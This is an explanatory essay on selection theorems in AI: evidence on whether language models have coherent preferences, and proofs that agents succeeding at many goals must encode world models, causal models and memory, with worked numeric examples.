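Competitors can also get better at beating their current rivals without improving overall. In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, yeast cells carrying a "killer" virus evolved into populations less fit than their ancestors. Selection was acting on the viruses inside each cell as well as on the cells. A game-playing program that trains only against its latest version can cycle in a similar way, learning to beat each new opponent while forgetting how to beat an old one.

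Financial markets should be a better case for selection, since success is measured in money and mistakes lose money directly. For example, two traders might repeatedly bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One believes the chance of heads is 60%, the other believes it is 50%, and each divides their wealth between heads and tails in those proportions. Each toss multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 0.6/0.5 on heads and by 0.4/0.5 on tails. The ratio typically grows about 2% a toss, which compounds to more than 20,000-fold after 500 tosses.

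Lawrence Blume and David Easley generalized this in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). If traders can bet on every possible event and are equally patient, and the economy's total resources stay within bounds, those with the most accurate beliefs eventually hold the wealth, whatever their attitude to risk. The result can fail if some events can't be traded. Even when it holds, market selection mainly favours accurate beliefs, and traders can still want very different things.

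### Measured coherence in language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models' preferences directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described 500 possible outcomes in short texts and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders to offset any bias toward the option listed first. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and a variance. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the statistical model predicts that the language model will choose the first 84% of the time.

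The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, the chance that a group of three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% if each preference were decided by a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. The largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when answering open questions. Some of the preferences were disturbing; for example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

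These results are good evidence that a short list of numbers can summarize many of a model's answers. But forcing a choice between two options assumes completeness instead of testing it. A model with no preference between two outcomes still has to name one, and a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent once the researchers average over both orders. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raised this problem in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). When they let GPT-4o give a neutral answer to comparisons of lives, much of the apparent ranking disappeared. The cycles may still be rare, but the exchange rates are poor evidence of what the model would do if it actually had to choose between lives.

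*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, gives a less orderly picture. It measures what models do over repeated attempts at a task and splits their error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. The paper defines "incoherence" as the share of the error due to variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9 and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error but an incoherence of 1.

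The tasks included science questions, programming and safety evaluations, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often equally or less coherent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

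A rise in variance's share of total error doesn't necessarily mean that a system is becoming more erratic. If squared bias falls from 4 to 0.5 while variance falls from 4 to 2, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though the model has improved on both. The measure also compares answers with the correct one, so it can't distinguish a system with no stable aim from one that has an aim and carries it out clumsily.

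The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over many answers to short questions, which removes most of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model could rank outcomes consistently on average and still lose track of its task after a hundred steps. Coherence rose with capability for short choices and easy tasks, but errors became less consistent as the work got longer. The models in both studies are several generations old, and newer agents complete much longer tasks, so the point at which agents start to drift has probably moved.

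Neither study shows how much of the change comes from reward. More capable models usually differ in size and data as well as in reinforcement learning, and a model could learn consistent rankings from the text it imitates. A better test would offer the same trades to checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run, including some trades where inconsistency had never reduced the model's reward. Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints in this way to study reward-seeking. If the model also became more consistent on the trades where inconsistency had never reduced its reward, training would be doing more than removing the inconsistencies that had.

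## Success at many goals and the world model it requires

A system that keeps succeeding may have to know how its surroundings work, whether or not training makes its preferences consistent. The usual citation for this idea is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970).

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In their set-up, a system produces an event, a regulator responds to it, and the event and response together determine an outcome. With a thermostat, the event could be the weather, the response could be heating or cooling, and the outcome could be the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the outcome's entropy is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcome's probabilities are, and it is zero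 when the outcome is certain.

Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally likely, and a regulator holds the room at 20 degrees on every mild or hot day. On cold days it turns on the heating only half the time, leaving the room at 12 degrees the other half. The room is then at 20 degrees with probability 5/6, and the entropy of its temperature is about 0.65 bits. Heating the room on every cold day brings the entropy to zero. In general, if a regulator responds to one event in ways that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the outcome that is more common overall.

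When two responses lead to the same outcome, a regulator can pick between them at random without doing worse. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each event, so its response is a function of the event. The theorem proves only this, but Conant and Ashby called the function a model of the system. They concluded that a designer must make a model, and that a brain must model its environment to regulate it well.

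A function can give the same response to every event. Suppose a heater has a cut-out that holds the room at exactly 30 degrees whenever the heater is on, whatever the weather. A regulator that never turns the heater off then achieves zero entropy in the room's temperature, but nobody could learn about the weather by watching the regulator. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives this as the reason not to read the theorem as a result about models.

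The overheated room also shows that a low-entropy outcome can be a bad one. A reader of *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) imagined streets that tend to fill with garbage and a regulator that only sometimes succeeds in clearing it. Doing nothing makes the outcome certain, so it counts as good regulation. Another reader replied that "good" here only meant keeping the outcome regular. Wentworth answered that one can define the outcome so that minimizing its entropy is the same as maximizing expected utility. But his construction adds coin flips to the outcome, and he agreed that the original proof doesn't cover it.

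Control theory has a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Ruffini (2025) describes in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. Its classical form covers linear systems. A controller that reliably cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady rocking motion, for example, it needs an oscillator of the same frequency. The copy is a real model, but only of the disturbance, and the principle applies only if the cancellation becomes perfect over time.

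Wentworth's repair instead considers a system that has to store what it has learned about the world before it finds out which task it will face. If every difference in the state of the world would change the best choice in some task, an optimal system has to store everything its observations reveal about that state. This result depends on the system facing a large set of possible tasks, since a regulator with a single task can succeed with a fixed response. The theorem of Richens and colleagues similarly depends on a variety of goals.

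### The theorem of 2025

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The policy is deterministic and goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal as part of its input. The theorem does not explain where that goal comes from.

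The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can be a chain of these, which the agent must complete in order, or a set of alternative chains, any one of which is enough. For example, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either completes a fixed series of repair steps or finds an engineer and reports the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. The agent's failure rate, its proportional shortfall from the best policy, must be at most δ for every goal of depth n or less.

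Theorem 1 concerns the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For every such p, the agent's policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound for a transition that happens half the time is:

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 201 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
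| 501 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent in the last row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, yet its choices are still enough to estimate the probability to within 0.1. For any failure rate below 1, a large enough depth makes the estimate as accurate as desired.

The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. With p = 0.01, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. A capable agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible without contradicting the theorem. Richens and colleagues accept this, and expect agents with limited horizons to learn mainly the more common transitions.

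### A bet on a sticking door

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot will push a sticking door 10 times, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The robot can choose between two goals. It can turn left at the start and then aim for at most k successful pushes, or turn right and aim for more than k. Its first move reveals its choice and comes before any push, so the robot can't learn the probability along the way.

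Once it has chosen, skill makes no further difference. The robot can always get back to the door, because every state is reachable, and each push is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success. Its chance of winning therefore depends only on k and on the door:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
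| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

An optimal robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 7, which happens only if the door's probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. An observer who knows nothing about the door can therefore learn its probability to within a few hundredths by checking the robot's first move at each value of k. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

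An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may take any bet that is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It can therefore choose either bet at k = 6 and k = 7 but must choose the better one at k = 5 and k = 8, so it switches at 6, 7 or 8. Richens and colleagues show that, in general, a robot with failure rate δ switches within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the expected number of successes.

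This explains why even a high failure rate is tolerable. Each push adds two sub-goals (reaching the door and seeing the required result) and the opening move adds one, so a depth of 501 allows 250 pushes. If p is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 7.9 successes, or 3.2% of the pushes. With a failure rate of 0.9, the switch can be about 3.2 standard deviations from the expected number, which gives the error of 0.1 in the earlier table. With more pushes, the standard deviation is a smaller share of the total, so the same failure rate gives a smaller error.

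The result avoids the objection that any behaviour can be described as maximizing something. Richens and colleagues point out that a theorem like Savage's may assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random, and those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. The bets in this result have real odds, so a robot that merely twitches will lose bets that a capable agent would win. The result depends on the premise that the agent succeeds, which a researcher can test without assuming anything about the agent's rationality.

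The definition requires competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only about one bet for each value of k. These bets are still complicated goals. For example, "at most 7 successes in 10 pushes" covers 968 orders of success and failure, each of which counts as a separate chain. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version that needs only choices between two chains. The number of goals the agent must handle still grows exponentially with depth, but far more slowly than the number of all goals, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n.

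### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

For goals of depth 1, the formula in Theorem 1 divides by zero and guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that a better proof could not fix this. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal about the state that immediately follows its first action, its policy need not place any limit on the transition probabilities.

The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Suppose pushing and pulling the door each open it with probability 0.2. A robot that always pushes is optimal. It would still be optimal if both probabilities were 0.9, or any other shared value from 0 to 1, so its choices don't reveal the probability.

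If pushing and pulling did differ, the robot's choice would reveal which works better, but not how often either works. With an immediate goal, an observer can compare different actions that aim at the same result. The bets compare different numbers of successes for the same action, and only that comparison lets the observer estimate the probability. Succeeding only at immediate goals may therefore require a system to know which action is best, but not to predict what will happen.

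### How demanding the premise is

Even a failure rate of 0.9 is demanding for long goals, because small shortfalls multiply. Suppose a goal has 250 parts, all of which must succeed, and an agent completes each part 99% as often as the best policy would. It then achieves the whole goal only about 8% as often, which is below the 10% that a failure rate of 0.9 requires. The agent in the row for depth 501 must therefore be very good at each part of some goals.

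Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent meets such a standard across all goals. They prove that any non-optimal policy without memory exceeds any given failure rate below 1 once goals are deep enough. The restriction to policies without memory makes this result less striking. A deterministic agent that reacts only to the current state and the goal can't turn left on its first visit to the lobby and right on its second, so it fails some simple goals however much it knows. The better reason to doubt that a real agent could keep one failure rate for all long goals is that small errors compound.

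Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time, using only goals whose difficulty depends on that transition. They also use different bets, in which the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For 10 pushes, an optimal agent prefers r + 1 if the door's probability is above (r + 1)/11. These thresholds are evenly spaced, so doubling the number of pushes roughly halves the gap between them, whereas the bound in Theorem 1 shrinks only as one over the square root of the depth.

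The method with the finer scale is precise only for agents that are close to optimal on the transition in question. If the transition has a probability of 0.7, the chance of exactly 7 successes in 10 attempts is 27% and the chance of exactly 8 is 23%, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.125 could choose either. In a 20-state test with a depth of 100, the guaranteed error bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under Theorem 1.

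Lu and colleagues also tried the method on a maze with 625 states, where the agent planned with an incomplete map built from its own experience. They put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

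This is a more realistic picture of what success implies. An agent that reliably gets through a few bottlenecks must have accurate information about them but can be wrong about the rest of the maze. However, deciding which transitions pass the check requires knowing each transition's true probability, or having a good estimate of it. The check therefore suits a simulator or a well-studied test site, and would be of little help in finding out what an agent knows about an environment its developers don't understand.

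### Recovering a model from agents that break the rules

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents that violate the theorem's premise. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. Each agent built a model from its experience and used it to plan. The recovery method had access only to the agent's choices, not to its model.

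The experiment used a simpler series of bets on unbroken runs of successes or failures. For the sticking door, ten successes in a row have a 2.8% chance, two failures in a row have a 9% chance and three failures have a 2.7% chance. An optimal agent would therefore bet on two failures over ten successes, but on ten successes over three failures. The method takes the midpoint between two and three failures, 2.5, and solves p^10 = (1 − p)^2.5, where p is the chance of success on each try. This gives an estimate of about 0.72.

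At every amount of experience and every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals that a better policy could have achieved. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. The average errors were:

| Steps of experience | Bets of depth 10 | Bets of depth 50 | Bets of depth 600 |
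|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of about 50, longer bets barely reduce the error, while more experience reduces it a lot, probably because the remaining error is in the agent's own model. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 random steps give an average of 100 tries of each. If each try has five equally likely results, an agent that estimated their probabilities by counting would be off by about 0.03 on average, close to the error in the bottom row. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the method recovers that model, including its mistakes.

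The experiment is good evidence that the method works on agents that fail some goals, as long as their average failure rate is low. It isn't evidence that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one, because the researchers built a model into every agent they tested. The environment was also tiny. The method requires separate bets for each combination of state, action and next state, so Richens and colleagues leave versions that could handle realistic environments to future work.

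### What a single reward reveals

Many reward-trained systems have one task and receive no goal as input. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much one can learn about an environment from the best policy for a single reward. Their answer is exact. If the environment has n states and m actions, the policy carries n log₂ m bits of information about it. (Here n is the number of states, not the depth of a goal.)

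Suppose there are three states and two actions, left and right. A policy that always does the same thing in the same state has to pick left or right three times, so there are 2³ = 8 possible policies. An observer who knows nothing about the environment treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The proof then has two parts:

1. Each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Take any environment where "always left" is best, and swap the effects of left and right in the first state. The best policy is now "right in the first state, left elsewhere". Swaps like this match the environments that favour one policy with those that favour any other, so each policy is best in one eighth of them.
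2. Ties almost never happen. Two policies earn exactly the same reward only if the transition probabilities coincide in a special way, and the chance of that is zero when the probabilities can take any value.

Learning which policy is best therefore rules out seven eighths of the possible environments, which is 3 bits of information. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere, whether the agent maximizes a discounted sum, a long-run average or a total over several steps.

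Three bits is also the most that a choice among eight policies could convey, so every part of the policy is informative, even if the policy is constant. An observer could learn nothing about the day's weather from the regulator that always kept its heater on. But an observer who knows that always choosing left is the best policy has learned about how the environment works, because that policy would not be best in most other environments.

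Still, this is a small amount of information. An environment the size of the one Richens and colleagues tested, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 1,900 transition probabilities that can vary independently. The best policy for one reward contains about 46 bits, or one bit for every 41 probabilities. The policy records only which action is best in each state. That isn't enough to predict how often a given action will succeed, and a different action may be best if the reward changes.

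The exact figure also depends on treating all environments as equally likely, or at least on having no prior reason to expect one action to do something different from another. Real environments often offer many equally good actions. If two switches control the same lamp, the agent's choice between them reveals nothing. An engineer who already knows that doors usually open with a push also learns little from seeing a robot push one. Harwood and colleagues assume an exactly optimal policy with no memory, and they leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy would carry.

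The two results differ because of how many choices an observer can see. A goal-conditioned agent has to choose well for each new goal, and an observer can infer every transition from those choices together. An agent with one reward shows only one choice in each state, so even perfect success at one task is much weaker evidence of a world model than success at many.

### Encoded in the policy

The main limit of the theorem, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, is that it proves the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. They add that the theorem supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. An enormous table that listed the right first move for every bet would pass the test. An observer could calculate the door's probability from the table, even though no entry contains that probability and nothing in the table predicts what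 a push will do.

They also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. The theorem allows for model-free training methods, such as the policy-gradient methods that Turner discussed, but it implies that if one of them produces an agent that succeeds at enough long goals, the agent's policy will contain the information that a model would have held. A developer therefore can't avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment works by choosing a model-free method.

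The method can also miss what an agent knows. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it, its poor bets would suggest that it was ignorant. Researchers who inspect a network's internal activity may find knowledge that its choices don't reveal. The method of Richens and colleagues needs only the choices, so it also works on a system whose internals are private but can't locate the model inside the network.

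## Changing environments, hidden states and memory

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that always see the true state of an environment whose transition probabilities never change. A real cleaning robot can't see behind closed doors, and somebody may rearrange the building overnight.

### Coping with changes

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep doing well when its environment changes. They describe the environment with a causal model, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects and specifies how likely each value of a variable is, given its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, as when an engineer wires a light to stay on.

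Suppose a corridor light is on exactly when the door at the far end is unlocked, either because the lock controls the light or because a caretaker unlocks the door when the light is on. A robot that can't operate the light can use it to choose a route in either case, and could succeed at any number of goals in the unchanged building without knowing which explanation is right. But the robot needs to know if an engineer wires the light to stay on. The door will then be unlocked if the caretaker responds to the light, but if the lock used to control the light, the light no longer indicates whether the door is unlocked.

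An agent therefore needs information about the consequences of its own actions to succeed at many goals in one environment. To succeed under interventions, it also needs information about how other parts of the environment affect one another.

In Richens and Everitt's set-up, an agent makes one decision after learning what has changed. Its decision doesn't affect the variables that matter to its utility, and at least one possible change alters which decision is best. The agent must have low regret under every intervention that reassigns a variable's values by a rule that doesn't depend on other variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions. In almost all environments, its choices then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model is exact if regret is zero, and its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small.

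The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches decisions. An example with numbers from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, shows how this works. A robot must wait for a courier at the front or back door, and gets utility 1 if it picks the right one and 0 otherwise. When the street is open, the courier comes to the front 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this tells the robot that somebody will keep the street open with probability q, and will otherwise send the courier to the back. The expected utilities are:

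- front: 0.7q
- back: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

They are equal when q is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An optimal robot waits at the front above this value and at the back below it. The observer finds this switching point by asking about many values of q, then calculates the probability that the courier comes to the front as 1/(2q) = 0.7. Similar questions about a closed street might show that the courier then comes to the front only 10% of the time, which would tell the observer how much closing the street affects the courier. For longer chains of causes, the method works backwards from the utility one variable at a time.

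A robot permitted a regret of up to 0.1 can choose either door when their expected utilities differ by no more than 0.1. It may therefore switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, which gives estimates from 0.64 to 0.78. Halving the permitted regret narrows the estimates to between 0.67 and 0.74. If closing the street changed the courier's probability by only two percentage points, the observer might not detect the effect.

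Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to learn what has changed. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. An agent with a causal model like this can also find good decisions for any other utility function over the same variables. An agent that pursues a single goal well under all such changes therefore has the information it needs to pursue many others.

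*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the theorem's agents receive a description of each change. One of the theorem's authors replied that coping without a description is harder, so an agent that copes must also have learned a causal model. This is correct, but the theorem's premise is harder to satisfy without descriptions. If the robot can't see the street and nobody tells it whether the street is open, neither door is a good choice in both cases. An agent without descriptions can meet the standard only if it can find out what has changed before it has to decide.

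The theorem also excludes decisions that change the environment. The robot's choice of door doesn't affect the courier, but a self-driving car affects the traffic around it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such decisions. It also gives conditions under which one robust agent's choices provide enough information to work out the best policies for every other agent in the same environment.

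Their workshop paper describes an AI system that controls a sprinkler. The system gains utility when the grass is wet and loses some when it uses water, and it knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. An observer can infer the chance of rain in each month from the system's choices under different interventions, but only if the observer already knows the utility function and how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The system must also be optimal under every mixture of interventions. The extension covers more realistic decisions but still requires a system that no developer could build for a complicated environment.

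### Low regret on average

Trained systems usually do well on most tasks and badly on some, and they often choose actions partly at random. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves selection theorems, in Wentworth's sense, that allow for both. These theorems assume only that an agent's average regret is low over a specified set of tests.

The central inequality concerns a choice between two bets. Suppose the better bet wins with probability u and the worse one with probability v, and the agent picks the worse bet with probability w. Its chance of winning is

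(1 − w)u + wv = u − w(u − v).

The best policy wins with probability u, so the agent's normalized regret, its shortfall as a proportion of the best result, is

δ = w(u − v)/u.

If an agent bets on whether a door will open or stay shut, and the better bet wins with probability 0.75, the worse bet wins with probability 0.25. An agent that chooses the worse bet with probability w has a regret of w × 0.5/0.75, or two thirds of w. If the regret is 0.05, the agent chooses the worse bet with probability 0.075.

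| Chance that the better bet wins | Largest possible probability of choosing the worse bet, if regret is at most 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 51% | No limit |
| 55% | 27.5% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 75% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 5.3% |

When the two bets are almost equally good, choosing the worse one costs little, so low regret reveals little about what the agent knows.

Averaging over tests also hides where the mistakes are. If every test is a choice between a 75% bet and a 25% bet, an agent that picks the worse bet with probability 7.5% on each test has an average regret of 0.05. An agent that always picks the better bet on 92.5% of the tests and always picks the worse one on the rest has the same average regret, but it could be entirely wrong about some parts of its environment. Low average regret is evidence that an agent has most of the information the tests require, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent has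 any particular piece of it.

Nayebi recovers approximate transition probabilities by applying the inequality to the bets on repeated attempts that Richens and colleagues used. Part of the error bound is proportional to average regret and doesn't shrink as goals get longer, unlike the bound in the 2025 theorem. Nayebi also notes that transition probabilities generally don't reveal how parts of the same state affect each other, which the robot needed to know about the light and the door.

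Cifuentes still requires the agent to do well on every goal but allows it to choose at random. The failure rate must then be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between two opposite bets wins half the time, and even a perfect agent wins at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate never exceeds 0.5, even though it knows nothing about the environment. Deterministic agents can't hedge in this way, and the 2025 theorem holds for them even with a failure rate of 0.9.

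### Predicting what the agent can't see

When part of the state is hidden, repeating an action may not repeat the same experiment. A robot that presses a lift button twice might find the lift working the first time and broken the second, with nothing on the panel to show the difference. Nayebi therefore tests predictions about observations. The agent has a history of what it has seen and done, receives a planned series of actions, and bets on whether a particular observation will follow.

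Simple bets of this kind reveal only which outcome is more likely. Whether pressing the button brings the lift within a minute 60% or 90% of the time, the best bet is that it will come. Nayebi proves that two environments with different probabilities can have the same best bet on every such test, so even a perfect agent's bets don't always reveal those probabilities.

Bets at several thresholds solve this problem by having the agent choose between betting on an outcome and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning, instead of between the outcome and its opposite. Suppose the lift comes 72% of the time, and ten lotteries have chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. An optimal agent bets on the lift over the seven lotteries from 5% to 65% and picks the other three lotteries over the bet, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7.

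With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of these estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and no regret, this gives a typical error of at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.05 raises the bound to about 0.32, which is too loose to be of much use, while an average regret of 0.001 gives about 0.07. Recovering an agent's probabilities this way therefore requires much lower average regret than finding out which outcomes it considers likelier.

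Cifuentes handles hidden states differently, by defining the goals in terms of the true states even though the agent can't see them. A sufficiently capable agent must then encode the transition probabilities, even if every room in its building looks the same. An agent can be this capable without seeing the states because it needs the probabilities only for its first move, when it chooses between two bets. The goals have no time limit, so it can then wander at random until it has made the required attempts, and it may reach a goal without ever finding out.

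As Cifuentes points out, the result fails if the goals concern observations instead. If every room looks the same, an agent can achieve all such goals without knowing anything about the rooms. The result might also fail if there is a penalty for taking too long, because random wandering would no longer be the best policy.

Goyal and Yadav study decision problems with hidden states (POMDPs) in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They add the assumption that the environment can restart from the beginning, which lets an observer recreate a history and then give the agent a different goal at the same point. They show that an agent optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

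If each of 20 observations has an even chance of turning out as it did before, recreating the history exactly takes about a million attempts on average. Goyal and Yadav show that an observer can instead accept histories that leave nearly the same probabilities for the hidden states. This greatly reduces the number of attempts and adds only a small, bounded error. Resets are easy in a simulator or a coding test, but much harder in a working office.

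### What memory must keep apart

An agent may have to remember something important that its current observation leaves out. Suppose a robot leaves the lift on either the second or the fifth floor, and the two lobbies look identical. A charger to the left is free 75% of the time on the second floor and 25% of the time on the fifth. If the robot's memory is the same on both floors, it must bet on a free charger with the same probability, q, on each.

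On the second floor, the worse bet gets probability 1 − q, so the regret is ⅔(1 − q). On the fifth floor it gets q, and the regret is ⅔q. The average is ⅓ whatever q is. Nayebi's memory theorem generalizes this calculation to show that an agent incurs regret if it uses the same memory state for histories that call for opposite confident bets. If cases like the two lobbies make up a tenth of the tests, and the robot confuses all of them, its average regret is at least 0.033. A robot with lower average regret must distinguish some of them.

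The theorem doesn't require the robot to remember everything. If the charger were free 75% of the time on one floor and 95% on the other, the same bet would be best on both, and the robot could forget which floor it was on without doing any worse. With threshold bets, it would need to remember the floor, because a lottery with an 85% chance of winning is better than a bet on the charger at 75% but worse than one at 95%.

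Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that must succeed in several versions of an environment without being told which one they are in. If two versions require different actions at the same place, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them. For example, if an agent takes the right action 95% of the time in each version, someone who could see only its memory could work out which action it was likely to take, and so identify the version 95% of the time.

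They illustrate this with ForkWorld, a maze in which a corridor leads to a fork with one goal above it and another below. In one version of the maze, the controls for up and down are swapped. After 5,000 training episodes, the agents' success rates were:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network, remembers positions | 75% |
| Recurrent network, remembers positions and actions | 78% |
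| No memory, but receives the version as input | 100% |

When the agents first reached the fork, a simple classifier couldn't identify the version from their internal activity, because nothing they had seen depended on the version. After agents with memory had entered one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time. For the agent without memory, the classifier's accuracy stayed at 50%.

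Missing information explains only part of the differences in success rates. An agent that always used the same control at the fork and kept going would succeed half the time, so the 19% result is partly a failure of training. A recurrent network that received the version as input reached only 78%, although it had all the information it needed.

The experiment also doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each version, which goes the right way the first time. No agent can match that in both versions of ForkWorld, because it can't tell them apart when it first arrives. The results still illustrate the idea that an agent has to remember the outcome of its first attempt.

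Yamin and colleagues' second theorem concludes that a model of what each action does next can be decoded from the agent's memory. It further assumes that the memory is sufficient to predict the value of many extra goals, each of which tests the next state. Predicting those values is already close to predicting the next state, so the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. The first theorem assumes much less, and it also requires much less of the agent's memory. In ForkWorld, one bit recording whether the controls are swapped would be enough.

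### How the tests determine the structure

Nayebi emphasises that what an agent must represent depends on its tasks. An agent can succeed without keeping a distinction that the tasks never test. Ignoring a distinction that they do test may also have little effect on its performance if one answer is nearly always right. For example, if a lift is certain to come in 95% of tests and certain not to come in the rest, an agent that always bets on the lift has an average regret of only 0.05, even if it knows nothing about when the lift breaks down.

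The same problem affects rare types of task. Suppose the correct bets win 75% of the time and the agent's average regret is 0.005. If one type of task makes up half the tests, Nayebi's bound implies that the agent can confuse histories that call for opposite bets in at most 3% of the comparisons for that type. If the type makes up only 1% of the tests, the agent could confuse such histories in every comparison for that type and still satisfy the bound.

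Nayebi also derives what the paper calls informational modularity. When tasks fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that each group needs. One shared memory could hold all of these distinctions, so the agent doesn't need a separate component for each group.

Another result is that when a hidden condition changes the right choice across many tasks, an agent that does well must keep track of it. Nayebi compares the function of this tracking to that of emotions, which influence attention and behaviour across different situations, but does not claim that such an agent feels anything. The comparison is loose, because a stored note that the lift is out of order could satisfy the theorem.

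### How closely ordinary training resembles these tests

Training a language model as a coding agent resembles the tests for hidden states. The agent sees only the files it opens, and two attempts that end with the same error message may need opposite corrections. If it forgets what it has already tried, it will probably lose reward. However, an agent that can reread its entire transcript satisfies the memory theorem automatically, because each history leaves it with a different record. The theorem is more informative about agents that have to summarize or discard earlier steps.

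Nayebi's assumption about average regret fits training better than a requirement to succeed at every goal, since training also averages over episodes. But developers usually measure reward and rarely know how well the best policy would do, so they can't tell how low the regret is.

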